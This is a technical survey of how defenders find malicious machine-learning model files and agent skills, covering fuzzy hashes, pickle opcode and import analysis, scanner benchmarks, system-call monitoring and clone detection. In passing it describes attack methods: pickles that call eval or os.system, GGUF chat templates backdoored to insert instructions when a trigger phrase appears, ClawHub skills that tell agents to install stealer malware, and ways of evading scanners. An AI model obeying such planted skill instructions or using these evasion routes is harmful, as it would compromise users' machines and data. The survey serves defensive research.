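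In *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means*, one of two comparisons from 2025, Thein, Pitropakis and colleagues grouped recent Windows malware by its hashes and concluded that TLSH separates families more cleanly than ssdeep. This is weak evidence because they judged the groups mostly by looking at plots and gave no accuracy figures. They also extracted numbers from the digests and measured straight-line distances between them instead of using the tools' own scores, and nothing in ssdeep's design makes such distances meaningful.

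The better study is *Family Ties* (2025), by Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues, who clustered 79,993 Windows malware samples from 1,177 families. They used strict thresholds of 70 for the ssdeep score and 30 for the TLSH distance.

| | ssdeep | TLSH |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Recall | 17.2% | 17.4% |
| Clusters with more than one sample | 6,501 | 6,613 |
| Clusters that mix families | 443 | 504 |

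Recall here is low when a family is split across many clusters, and both tools split nearly all of the families this way. The precision is a little inflated because ssdeep left 44% of the samples alone in a cluster, where they automatically count as correct. Leaving those out lowers the precision to about 94%. Every file in the collection was malware, so a mistake means confusing two malicious families, and the study doesn't measure how often either tool would flag harmless files.

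Nine of ssdeep's ten largest clusters mixed malware families, six of them probably because the samples shared a tool, such as an installer or a program that compresses executables. One cluster held 173 samples from 19 families, all built with the same tool for turning scripts into programs. The hashes had correctly matched the wrapping that the tool added, which was unrelated to the malicious code. AI artifacts also contain a lot of wrapping, which could cause the same problem.

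It is unclear whether learned digests would do better. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) could not compare them with TLSH or ssdeep, because its dataset contained no raw files.

### A 15 GB model

Nobody seems to have published measurements of ssdeep, sdhash, TLSH or LZJD on large model files. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) surveys the nearest work, which uses learned hashes of the weights to spot copied models. The claims below about model files are therefore inferred from how the algorithms work and need testing.

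Take a malicious model stored as a single 15 GB file, with 7.5 billion weights of two bytes each and a payload of 500 bytes. By the formula above, ssdeep's block size is 3 × 2²⁶ bytes, or about 201 MB. (A version that rounds up instead of down would use 403 MB.) So one character of the hash stands for roughly 200 MB of the file. Here is what a defender should expect when comparing other files with this one:

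| New file | Expected ssdeep score |
|---|---|
| The clean original, without the payload | about 99 |
| The malicious model after light fine-tuning | 0 |
| The malicious model with its tensors shuffled | 0 |
| The malicious model quantised to 4 bits | 0 |
| The payload by itself | 0 |

The clean original scores 99 because the payload lies within one piece and changes one character of the hash. That character has a 1 in 64 chance of staying the same, in which case the score is 100.

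Fine-tuning has the opposite effect. Each piece holds about 100 million weights, so even if training altered only one weight in a million, each piece would contain about 100 altered weights and would almost certainly change. Every piece therefore gets a new hash, and the new string resembles the old one only by luck. The chance that the two strings share a run of seven characters is about one in a billion. Barring that coincidence, a fine-tuned copy can score above zero only if around 1.4 GB of consecutive bytes stay unchanged, which can happen when someone trains the last few layers and freezes the others.

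The remaining zeros have simpler causes. Tensors in Wang and colleagues' sample averaged 42 MB, so each piece holds about five, and shuffling the tensors changes the contents of nearly every piece. Quantising to 4 bits shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, so the block sizes differ by a factor of four, which is too much for ssdeep to compare the hashes. The payload alone would have a block size of 6 bytes, so ssdeep can't compare it with the model file either.

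The harmless file scores as nearly identical to the malicious one, while real variants score as unrelated, so no threshold can separate the variants from the harmless file. A defender who used ssdeep on whole model files would get a false match for the clean version of every infected model and miss almost every variant whose weights had changed.

sdhash should do better with a large payload. If someone attached a 5 MB trojan to the model, as in the GGUF files that Düzgün found, the trojan's own digest could still match the corresponding part of the model's digest. The model's digest would be large, at 300 to 450 MB. Comparing two such digests would take more than a trillion comparisons between filters, though comparing one with the digest of a small trojan is much cheaper. A 500-byte payload is out of reach, because sdhash needs at least 512 bytes of input, as Haruyama notes in *fn_fuzzy*. 

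How well sdhash recognises the weights themselves depends on how many of them have changed. A 64-byte sequence holds 32 weights, so about 72% of sequences stay the same if fine-tuning changes 1% of the weights at random, but only 3% do if it changes 10%. sdhash's measure of how rare a sequence is may also not suit weights, because its statistics come from ordinary files and, as Raff and Nicholas point out, it comes with no tool for recalibrating them.

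TLSH has the opposite problem, in that light fine-tuning would barely change a model's digest, but many unrelated models may also have similar digests. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format for weights, one byte holds the sign and most of the information about a number's size. Most weights in a language model are close to zero, so this byte takes the same few values repeatedly. For 0.02 it is 3C in hexadecimal, and for −0.02 it is BC. The other byte is close to random. This pattern has little to do with what a model has learned, so unrelated models in bfloat16 have similar byte patterns. If they have the same architecture, their files are also the same length. TLSH would then report a small distance between them, though how small is an open question. The payload makes no visible difference, since it adds about 3,000 triplets to 90 billion.

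LZJD would also have trouble telling the clean model from the malicious one. Even if the payload contributed one in ten thousand of the file's substrings, a sample of 1,024 would usually contain none of them, and 500 bytes in 15 GB contribute a far smaller share. The score might still fall if the payload is near the beginning, because each substring that LZJD collects depends on the ones before it. When Raff and Nicholas added random bytes to the start of documents, making them 10% longer, the average score was 41, although about 91% of each new file was still the original.

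A more basic obstacle is that LZJD stores each substring as a 32-bit number, and only 4.3 billion such numbers exist. If a 15 GB file yields one new substring for every seven or eight bytes, its roughly two billion substrings would fill nearly half of the available numbers. Two unrelated models would then appear to have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.3 because of collisions. Using 64-bit numbers would avoid these collisions but double the length of the digest.

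### Compressed containers

Compression makes matters worse for all four. A compressor encodes each part of a file using what came before it, so a small change near the beginning can alter most of the output that follows. If someone slightly changed the payload at the start of one of the ReversingLabs pickles, the new 7z container could have few bytes in common with the old one, even if the rest of the pickle was the same.

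The two versions of the Android data in Raff and Nicholas's table differed only in compression, so the results give some idea of how much compression lowers accuracy. Unpacking the apps raised ssdeep's accuracy from 13.6% to 24.2% and LZJD's from 81.3% to 87.5%. Raff and Nicholas describe the compression in these packages as light, so a tighter format might well lower accuracy more. As with exact hashes of chunks, the tool should unpack the archive first.

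Encrypting or re-encoding the payload inside a file defeats all four measures in the same way, until someone reverses it.

### Small files

Fuzzy hashes make much more sense for the small files in a repository (pickles extracted from their containers, scripts and configuration files). For example, the commands in Rapid7's two 495-byte files differ by one letter. If that is the only difference between the files, ssdeep's 6-byte block size usually confines the change to one or two characters of its hash, and the score should be well above 90. TLSH should report a distance close to 0, because the letter affects only 18 of about 2,900 triplets. sdhash can't hash these files because they are 17 bytes too short.

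Scripts and configuration files also avoid the chain reactions that Pagani and colleagues found in compiled programs. If someone replaces a server address in a Python script with a longer one, the text after it shifts but doesn't change, and ssdeep and LZJD tolerate that fairly well. ssdeep handles renaming a variable throughout the script less well, because the small changes are scattered, so TLSH is the better choice in that case.

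*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses fuzzy hashes in roughly this way on the European supercomputer LUMI, to identify software that people run under uninformative names such as "a.out". It computes ssdeep hashes of users' programs, and separately hashes the readable text and the list of function names in each program. For Python, it hashes the script, because the running program is always the same interpreter. The first trial, with 12 volunteers and 2.3 million processes, showed that computing these hashes routinely is practical, but no one in the trial was trying to avoid recognition.

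False matches remain likely even in small files. Two harmless configuration files for the same architecture may differ in only a few values. A malicious file that differs from them in a single line, which points to the attacker's code, will closely resemble both. A match on the whole file is therefore only a reason to read that line.

Pickles have the same weakness. Suppose a model's pickle is 50 KB long, mostly a routine description of the tensors, and an attacker adds 500 bytes at the front. ssdeep's block size would be 768 bytes, so the addition would affect only one or two of the roughly 65 characters in the hash, and the clean pickle would score around 97 against the malicious one. But in the older pickle versions that PyTorch uses, stored objects are numbered, so an extra object at the front can change the number of every later one. These changes run through the whole file, like the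 shifted references in a compiled program, and could reduce the score from 97 to 0.

Both problems come from hashing the payload together with the routine description around it. A fuzzy hash of the payload alone would be a much better indicator, but a tool has to read the pickle as a sequence of instructions to separate the payload from the description.

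## Comparing the instructions inside a model file

A pickle is a small program, so a tool that reads its instructions can separate the payload from the description of the tensors. Python runs the program on a simple virtual machine that keeps its values on a *stack*, where each new item goes on top. Most of the instructions, or *opcodes*, push a piece of data such as a number or a string. Among the few more powerful ones, GLOBAL imports a Python function or class by name and pushes it, and REDUCE calls a function with the arguments pushed after it. When the program stops, the item on top of the stack is the loaded object.

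Kellas and colleagues explain that pickle needs function calls to rebuild complicated objects. The class of such an object can define a `__reduce__` method that returns a function and its arguments. Saving the object writes both into the pickle, and loading the pickle calls the function, whatever it is.

Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, print part of the program from a malicious model called jossefharush/gpt2-rs. Without the bookkeeping, it goes like this:

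| Opcode | Argument | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO | 2 | Declares the pickle version |
| GLOBAL | `__builtin__ eval` | Imports eval, which runs text as Python code |
| BINUNICODE | a string of Python code | Pushes the string |
| REDUCE | none | Calls eval on the string |

The string downloads more code from the website Pastebin and runs it.

A tool can read all this without running it. Python's *pickletools* module goes through a pickle and returns each opcode with its argument and position, and Python's documentation calls it the safer option for untrusted files. Newer pickles often use a variant of GLOBAL that takes the name from strings already on the stack, so the tool must track the stack to recover the name. A defender can then compare the list of imports, the sequence of opcodes and the set of strings.

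### Imports

Suppose a harmless PyTorch file imports four standard functions and classes, which is a typical number. For 12 of the 16 libraries that Kellas and colleagues studied, the models used between three and five. A malicious file imports the same four and also os.system, which runs a command on the user's machine. The files share four of five distinct imports, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.8, even though only the fifth import makes the second file dangerous.

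Weighting each import by its rarity fixes this. If an import occurs in n of N files, a common choice of weight is

w = ln(N / n)

and the weighted similarity is the total weight of the shared imports divided by the total weight of all the imports in either file. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, give counts that allow a rough estimate. They found about 363,000 models in pickle-based formats on Hugging Face, and only 18 uses of os.system or posix.system, its equivalent on Unix-like systems. That gives os.system a weight of 9.9. If each standard import occurs in 90% of files, its weight is only 0.1.

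| Files compared | Jaccard similarity | Weighted similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The harmless file and the malicious file | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| The malicious file and a pickle that imports only os.system | 0.20 | 0.96 |

The weights reverse the ranking. The harmless file now looks unrelated, and the two files that run system commands look nearly identical.

Rarity is still an imperfect sign of harm. Zhao and colleagues also counted 3,775 uses of getattr, a function that looks up part of an object by name, and none of those they inspected was malicious. Unusual libraries are a bigger problem. Kellas and colleagues observed 34 different imports in models made with flair, a text-processing library. If a harmless flair model had all 34 and a malicious one had the same 34 plus os.system, their Jaccard similarity would be 34/35, or 0.97. Weighting would barely help, because the flair imports are rare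 too. If one model in 10,000 used them, the weighted similarity would also be 0.97. The defender would have to exclude the imports that are normal for flair before comparing the models.

A tool can also compute an exact hash of the imports in the order they occur. Analysts of Windows malware use a similar hash, called an imphash. The hash of a model file stays the same when an attacker changes the server address or the weights, since neither affects the imports. Adding one import, or moving the payload into a model from another library, changes it completely. It is therefore most useful for finding batches of files that an attacker produced with the same script.

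### Opcodes, strings and pattern rules

The usual way to compare opcode sequences is to split them into *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive opcodes, and measure the overlap. The four opcodes in the table above contain three 2-grams: PROTO–GLOBAL, GLOBAL–BINUNICODE and BINUNICODE–REDUCE. A harmless program that printed a string would contain the same three, so opcodes without their arguments are weak evidence. A large model also has hundreds of REDUCE calls that rebuild tensors, so adding a malicious one hardly changes the overlap. Unusual sequences can still be a clue. One malicious file in Kellas and colleagues' collection has several STOP opcodes, whereas an ordinary pickle ends at the first.

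Strings contain the commands and server addresses that a payload uses. Exact matching on them works until the attacker changes servers. Zhao and colleagues found ten malicious models from an account called star23, whose reverse shells contacted servers in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. An indicator based on one address would have missed most of them.

A *pattern rule* describes what stays the same and leaves the rest open. YARA, the standard language for such rules, lets an analyst list strings and patterns with wildcards and specify how many of them a file must contain. A rule for these models could require code that opens a connection and starts a shell, whatever the address. (Alternatively, a defender could compute a fuzzy hash of the extracted code.)

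Zhao and colleagues apply YARA rules to code decompiled from pickles. They combine the rules with *taint analysis*, which traces whether data from one function, such as one that reads system settings, reaches another, such as one that sends data over the internet. Of the 91 malicious models they found this way, 76 were pickles or close variants. They had no labelled test set, so the number of missed variants is unknown.

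### Keras layers and GGUF templates

The other 15 malicious models used Keras, a framework that saves a model as a ZIP archive. A file in the archive, config.json, describes the model's layers. An older Keras format, HDF5, stores a similar description. Most layers are standard, but a *Lambda layer* can hold any Python function, stored as bytecode, the compiled form that Python runs.

The presence of a Lambda layer is weak evidence that a model is malicious. Zhao and colleagues found 72 of them, most of which were probably harmless. Comparing the functions inside the layers is better. Zhao and colleagues decompile the bytecode into source code, and a defender can then compare its imports and strings as with a pickle. This also helps match variants whose bytecode differs only because they were compiled with different versions of Python.

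The names in config.json should be treated the same way. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues found that the file could name an ordinary Python function as a layer, and Keras would import and call it (*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, 2025). Keras has since restricted this, but many people still use old versions, for which config.json is effectively another list of imports.

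In a GGUF file, the instructions most worth comparing are in the chat template, which is stored as text in the metadata field tokenizer.chat_template. The original publisher's version is usually public. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a strict check that standardises spacing and line endings, removes comments, and compares the SHA-256 hash of the result with that of a trusted copy. The check allows only cosmetic edits, and it is useless if the trusted copy is malicious.

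Fogel and colleagues instead compare templates line by line, which shows what someone has added. The added lines are much more informative here than a similarity score. If an attacker adds eight lines to a template of 200 distinct lines, the two versions share 200 of 208 lines, so their Jaccard similarity is still 0.96. But companies routinely customise templates, for instance to include their own standing instructions to the model, and these edits also show up as differences. Fogel and colleagues think this would cause too many false matches for the check to be practical at scale.

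Fogel and colleagues propose a pattern rule for detecting the backdoor itself. It looks for a loop over the messages, a test for a specific phrase in the user's message, and an instruction that the template inserts if the phrase is there. Harmless templates contain each of these, but they should rarely contain all three together with a web address or commanding language. The researchers write that the rule would have caught both poisoned files in their evaluation. They give no false positive rate, though Hugging Face has few enough distinct templates to measure it on all of them. They acknowledge that an attacker can disguise the pattern by encoding or rearranging the template's text.

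### How well lists of functions work

Most scanners use something simpler than any of these similarity scores. They have a *denylist* of dangerous functions and flag any file that imports one. A restricted loader does the opposite, with an *allowlist* of permitted functions, and refuses everything else. Kellas and colleagues tested both kinds on their 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, and Ali and Case later ran more scanners on the same files:

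| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | denylist | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | denylist | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | denylist and known vulnerabilities | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | pickle code analysis | 82 | 252 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | one allowlist | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | an allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 |

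(One sentence in Kellas and colleagues' paper says that ModelScan had no false positives, but their own results table and Ali and Case's rerun both give 16.)

All 16 of ModelScan's false matches came from getattr, a function that Zhao and colleagues had found to be common and harmless. A denylist gives getattr the same weight as os.system. Of the nine malicious models ModelScan missed, five used functions that were not on its list and three fetched their payloads only while loading. The ninth was the file with several STOP opcodes, which ModelScan stopped reading at the first one. Fickling performed very poorly because it couldn't parse PyTorch's archives.

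The test set probably makes ModelScan look more effective than it is. Some of the malicious models came from Zhao and colleagues' scan, which used ModelScan as a first filter, so malicious models that ModelScan couldn't recognise were less likely to be included.

PickleBall analyses the source code of the library used to create a model to work out which functions and classes the library's models could need. It then builds two allowlists, one of what a pickle may import and one of what it may call. For sentence-transformers, a popular library for comparing texts, the import list has 1,087 entries and the call list has 61. If a pickle imports something else, PickleBall replaces the import with an empty stand-in and raises an error only if the stand-in is used. A harmless model can therefore load even if its unused metadata contains an unexpected import.

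Of PickleBall's 51 refusals, 44 involved two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, whose files refer to the same code by different names. For example, the allowlist had `yolov5.models.common.Conv` and the file had `models.common.Conv`. Any comparison of imports will treat such names as different code unless it translates them first.

The refusal rates also depend heavily on the choice of models. The weights-only loader refused 38% of the harmless models here, but all 95 came from four libraries. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickles and found that 15.4% had at least one file the loader would refuse.

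A deeper weakness of denylists is that an attacker can get the same effect through a function that is not on the list. Nambiar and colleagues tested this by adding payloads to harmless models. PickleScan and ModelScan each detected all 1,000 models with payloads that Zhao and colleagues had found in real models, but only 44 of another 1,000 whose payloads ran commands through functions from little-known Python packages. Neither scanner flagged any of the 2,025 harmless models in the test. An allowlist resists this kind of evasion much better, because an obscure function is no more likely to be on it than a well-known one. Attackers can still combine permitted functions in harmful ways, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attacks on models.

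General antivirus software is no substitute for comparing the instructions inside a model file. When Nambiar and colleagues uploaded five known malicious models to VirusTotal, none of its 64 scanners flagged any of them.

### Labels on Hugging Face

Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners that Hugging Face runs on uploads. With the site's permission, they uploaded seven malicious files and four harmless ones, and recorded the overall label, which is the most severe verdict from any scanner.

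Two of the harmless files had a Lambda layer that did nothing, and both got the label "Unsafe". JFrog's scanner wrongly reported malicious code in them. Protect AI's scanner marked them as suspicious but found no issue with a Lambda layer that started a shell. Apparently neither scanner could reliably tell a harmless function from a harmful one.

Four of the malicious files were labelled "Unsafe", and one got no label because a scan never finished. The other two were in the format of Skops, a model-sharing library that Hugging Face introduced. No scanner supported the format, and Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe". PickleScan, which Hugging Face also runs on uploads, had a similar problem with one of the four "Unsafe" files. The file was an ordinary pickle with the extension .skops, and PickleScan reported "not a pickle", although other scanners caught it. PickleScan recognised the same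 file once it was renamed to end in .pkl. Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that Hugging Face can label a file "Safe" when no scanner supports its format.

### Comparing behaviour

Whichever function a payload uses, it can only open a file, contact a server or start a program through a request to the operating system, known as a *system call*. A tool can load the model in isolation, record the system calls and compare them with known behaviour.

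ModelTracer, an early tool of this kind, looks for four system calls, including those that start a program or connect to a server. On Kellas and colleagues' test set, it flagged no harmless models but missed 40 of the 84 malicious ones, partly because it ignores reading and writing files. In real use, however, it did flag harmless models. According to Ali and Case, they made up 84% of the models it flagged in its developers' own study.

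DynaHug, a tool by Nambiar and colleagues, counts how often each system call occurs while a model loads. A classifier trained only on harmless models then flags any model whose counts differ too much from theirs, so DynaHug makes no comparison with malicious models. Nambiar and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of three tasks, using popular models from Hugging Face, because they expected models for the same task to behave alike.

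| Task | Harmless models flagged | Real malicious models missed | Models with added payloads missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 1 of 2,025 | 0 of 25 | 14 of 2,000 |
| Text classification | 28 of 2,004 | 0 of 4 | 15 of 2,000 |
| Feature extraction | 18 of 2,017 | 4 of 17 | 6 of 2,000 |

The text-generation classifier missed 14 malicious models when it used the count of each system call, and 339 when it used only whether each call had occurred. Adding 2-grams of system calls reduced the misses to 1 but raised the number of harmless models flagged from 1 to 33. If one model in 3,500 is malicious, as in Ali and Case's scan, the classifier would flag about 57 harmless models for every malicious one with 2-grams, and fewer than two without them.

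These excellent results did not hold on a different test set. When Ali and Case ran DynaHug on Kellas and colleagues' 336 files, it flagged every one. They explain that the classifier had been trained on text-generation models, so models for other tasks and libraries looked abnormal. The test is harsh, because DynaHug needs a classifier for each task, but realistic, because a defender will often receive models for which no classifier exists.

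ModelShield, Ali and Case's own tool, has 195 attack patterns. Loading a model can trigger thousands of system calls from PyTorch and other software, so ModelShield first links each call to the model operation that caused it, even when the model starts other processes. To match a pattern, a model must carry out a sequence of related steps. In the pattern for stealing a password file, for example, the model opens the file, reads it, connects to an outside server and sends data over that connection. For some patterns, ModelShield also checks that the amount of data sent is plausible given the amount read. A model that reads a system file and separately downloads its weights should not match.

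On the 336 files, ModelShield flagged no harmless models but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. Of those 37, 23 ran but did nothing that ModelShield counts as harmful, and 16 of the 23 only printed text. Nine needed Windows or missing software packages, four were broken, and one seems to have had no payload. After Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected five more. Whether a payload that only prints text counts as a missed variant depends on the purpose of the comparison. It does no damage, but a defender may want to know that somebody has tested the technique.

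ModelShield is strongest against variants that evade denylists. It detected all 29 published variants, while the best static scanner, ModelAudit, caught only 19. Replacing one function with another or adding a layer of compression does not change the system calls the payload eventually makes.

It has also found malicious models in live use. One of the 41 from its main scan was presented as a version of Qwen2, a language model that would need about 300 MB of weights. The file was only 10.2 kB, and it opened a reverse shell. It had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads. By August 19, 2026, Ali and Case had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including one that ModelShield detected within an hour of upload.

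Of the first 41 models, 19 did nothing harmful until someone used them, so a tool like DynaHug that monitors only loading would miss nearly half. ModelScan detected 12 of the 41 and ModelAudit 38, but this comparison favours ModelShield because it had found all 41. Ali and Case therefore ran the static scanners on 10,000 models and checked every alert by hand. The scanners flagged 565 models between them, of which eight were malicious, a precision of 1.4%. ModelShield had detected five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed before the payload ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

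Running models is slow. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds, compared with 2.3 for ModelScan and 0.07 for PickleScan, and one copy can process about 4,900 models a day. Ali and Case also limited it to files of up to 5 GB, which excludes many language models, and it runs only on Linux. Because it also misses dormant payloads, they recommend using both static scanners and tools that run the model. A sensible arrangement would be to run a static scanner on everything and ModelShield on whatever the scanner flags. This would remove most of the false matches but would also miss anything the static scanner missed.

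Monitoring system calls cannot detect harm that is only in the model's output. A poisoned chat template or a backdoor in the weights can make a model give wrong answers while its system calls look normal.

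## Finding copies of malicious code and agent skills

The written instructions in an agent skill can also do harm without causing unusual system calls, but a defender may recognise them as a copy of something already known. Software engineers have studied copied code for decades. They call the copies *clones* and usually distinguish four types, which Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, adapt to skills:

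| Type | What differs from the original | What usually still matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only layout and comments | Tokens |
| 2 | Names and values, such as a server address | Tokens, with names and values replaced |
| 3 | Some statements | Syntax tree or dependence graph |
| 4 | Most of the code, though it does the same job | Embedding |

*Tokens* are the smallest units of code, such as names, operators and brackets. A tool that compares tokens ignores changes to spacing and comments, even though those changes alter a file's hash. It can also replace every variable name and value with a placeholder, so that `host = "a.com"` and `server = "b.org"` both become `NAME = TEXT`.

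This is enough to catch a real case that *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes. A reverse shell from a malicious package on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, later turned up in an agent skill called math-calculator, with only the server address changed. But replacing every name would turn both `print(x)` and `eval(x)` into `NAME(NAME)`, so a harmless line would match a dangerous one. To avoid this, the tool should keep the names of built-in and library functions.

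Adding a statement interrupts the sequence of tokens. A *syntax tree* is less affected because it represents a program as nested parts (functions, loops, calls), and the added statement leaves most branches unchanged. A *dependence graph* connects each statement to the statements that supply its data or decide whether it runs. Swapping two unrelated statements changes the tokens and the tree but not the graph. But graphs are slow to compare, and both trees and graphs require code that a tool can parse.

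An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from a piece of code or text. The network learns to give similar lists to inputs with similar meanings, so cosine similarity can match two programs that do the same job in different ways, but it can also match programs that merely share a subject.

### Families of malicious packages

Most of the evidence on how often attackers copy their own code comes from PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) examined an early collection of 174 malicious packages and found that 157 (90%) belonged to 21 clusters of packages that shared code or depended on one another. The largest cluster had 36 packages. Its creator published 11 of them within 15 minutes, and the other 25 within half an hour two weeks later.

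Many of these copies are so close to the original that an exact hash can find them, if it leaves out whatever the attacker has to change. Every npm package needs a unique combination of name and version, so Sejfia and Schäfer hashed each package without those two fields in *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022). They tried this on all 96,287 package versions published in one week of 2021. The hash identified 18 copies of known malicious packages, 17 of them on the same day, and flagged no harmless packages. It also found copies of malicious packages that their machine-learning classifiers had just caught. But the classifiers found most of the week's 95 malicious packages.

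Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild*, looked for less exact copies among 6,320 malicious packages. They converted each package's code into a syntax tree and the tree into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. They then grouped the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of several centres. This produced 116 groups:

| Source | Groups | Average packages per group |
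|---|---|---|
| npm | 76 | 18 |
| PyPI | 36 | 137 |
| RubyGems (packages for the Ruby language) | 4 | 8 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly re-release the same code under a new name. That is plausible, but the 116 groups aren't necessarily 116 families, because k-means puts every package in a group, even a package that resembles no other. The researchers checked groups by hand but had no labelled data to measure how often the grouping was wrong.

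Their study also shows why a knowledge base should keep the code itself. They collected reports of 23,425 malicious packages but could obtain only 9,003 of them, because registries delete malicious packages and many security companies don't share their copies. For the rest they had only a name and a version, which don't help to recognise a renamed copy. The knowledge base also has to add records quickly, since 80% of the groups were active for only several days.

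### The ClawHavoc campaign

Agent skills have the same problem on a large scale. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent, find skills on the ClawHub marketplace. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. On February 1, the security company Koi Security disclosed a campaign it called ClawHavoc. Koi first counted 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign, according to *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026).

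Four days later, *ClawHavoc*, a report from the Chinese security company Antiy, gave a much higher count of at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts. One account, hightower6eu, had published 677 of them, including 354 on January 31. A second had published 390, so two accounts were responsible for 90% of the total.

The typical skill looked like a useful tool, such as a cryptocurrency tracker, but came with instructions to first install a "helper" program, which was malware. On a Mac, it could be Atomic Stealer, which takes passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The instructions took up only a few lines of documentation that could run to 500–700 lines. In other skills, the harmful code was in a separate Python or JavaScript file.

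Removing one of these skills leaves the others available. Antiy found 60 skills from a third account still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. Attackers can also get around account blocks. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, observed them republishing the same skill under new names and accounts, which leaves only its content to match.

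Copies can also outlast a takedown. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, describe a campaign on another marketplace that accumulated over 1.7 million installations in July 2026. The hosting platforms removed the malicious listings and repositories within twelve hours of being told, but copies survived on sites that had mirrored the listing, in other people's repositories and on the machines of users who had installed the skill.

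### A narrow sample

Copying makes malicious skills easier to find, but it also makes detection tools look better than they are. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published. Of these, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite like the "helper" program, and 609 (86.6%) were meant to deliver malware. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703 skills (81%).

Guo and colleagues started with skills that others had reported and then looked for more from the same accounts. This favours prolific publishers and may explain some of the concentration. But Antiy's count was even more concentrated, so the overall pattern is probably right.

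VirusTotal's recall (its true positive rate) depended on the types of attack in the test set. It detected 99.3% of the 609 skills that delivered malware, but only 7 of the 66 in the next three largest groups, which stole data, stole credentials or gained extra privileges. Guo and colleagues also generated 3,214 malicious skills to cover a much wider range of attacks, and confirmed that each one worked as intended. VirusTotal's recall was 87.9% on the real skills and 21.6% on the full collection.

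Such a sample could raise a similarity measure's score even more. If a researcher put half of the 703 skills in a knowledge base and tested on the other half, most of the test skills would have near-copies in the knowledge base. Almost any measure would score well, but the result would be weak evidence that it could detect the next campaign. A fairer test would keep all the skills from each campaign together, in either the knowledge base or the test set.

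ClawHub now screens skills with VirusTotal and another scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills between February and May 2026 that the screening had not blocked. One was padded with extra data to exceed the scanners' size limits.

### Comparing a skill in three parts

Zhu and colleagues built SkillReuse, a tool to find copied skills. It splits a skill's main file, SKILL.md, into metadata (such as the name and description), prose instructions and blocks of code. The tool compares these parts separately because someone who adapts a skill may rewrite one and leave the others unchanged.

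SkillReuse gives a word in a part a higher weight if it is frequent there and rare in other skills. This scheme, called *TF-IDF*, uses rarity in the same way as the weights for imports in pickles. The tool then condenses each part's weights into 256 numbers, so that words that tend to occur together count as related. Finally, it computes the cosine similarity between the two skills separately for their metadata (m), prose (p) and code (c).

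It also multiplies these similarities in pairs, giving mp, pc and mc. A product is high only if both similarities are high, so it measures whether two parts match at once. Two further numbers complete the set. One is the TF-IDF similarity of the whole files, and the other is how alike they are in shape, for example in length and number of code blocks. A logistic formula turns the eight numbers, x₁ to x₈, into a score between 0 and 1:

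score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₈x₈))

The weights w₁ to w₈ and the constant b come from training on pairs of skills that the researchers had labelled as clones or unrelated.

One real pair shows why the separate parts matter. The original skill teaches an agent to test websites for a flaw that exposes one user's data to another, and it contains 26 blocks of code. A second author moved the code into other files and replaced the instructions with links to them, but left the first author's name in the metadata. Here are the similarities and their products:

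| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Metadata, m | 0.95 |
| Prose, p | 0.60 |
| Code, c | 0 |
| mp | 0.57 |
| pc | 0 |
| mc | 0 |

A tool that compares only code finds nothing in common between the pair, and the average of the three similarities is only 0.52. But the product of the metadata and prose similarities is 0.57, which shows that both match reasonably well. If the prose had been unrelated, with a similarity of 0.10, the product would have been less than 0.10. SkillReuse identified the pair as a clone.

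The zero for code is ambiguous, though, because it can mean either that code is missing or that the two skills have completely different code. Zhu and colleagues want missing code to count as a lack of evidence, not as evidence that the skills differ, but none of the eight numbers records whether code is missing. The model could distinguish these cases only through the whole-file and shape similarities.

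### Results on labelled pairs

To test SkillReuse, Zhu and colleagues assembled 300 pairs of skills, half of them clones. They took 75 of the clone pairs from GitHub, which records when one repository is a copy of another. They made the other 75 by altering real skills in seven ways, such as renaming things, removing sections or having a language model rewrite the whole text. Of the 150 unrelated pairs, 100 were *hard negatives*, meaning pairs that look alike, such as two skills for managing the same software.

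The table compares SkillReuse with simpler methods, including MinHash on short runs of characters. *F1* combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R). Rewritten clones are type 4 clones.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on rewritten clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillReuse | 95.2% | 92.7% | 0.939 | 81% |
| TF-IDF on the whole file | 89.7% | 86.7% | 0.881 | 67% |
| Prose only | 81.4% | 84.7% | 0.830 | 60% |
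| MinHash | 96.2% | 67.3% | 0.792 | 19% |
| Code only | 80.2% | 67.3% | 0.732 | 40% |

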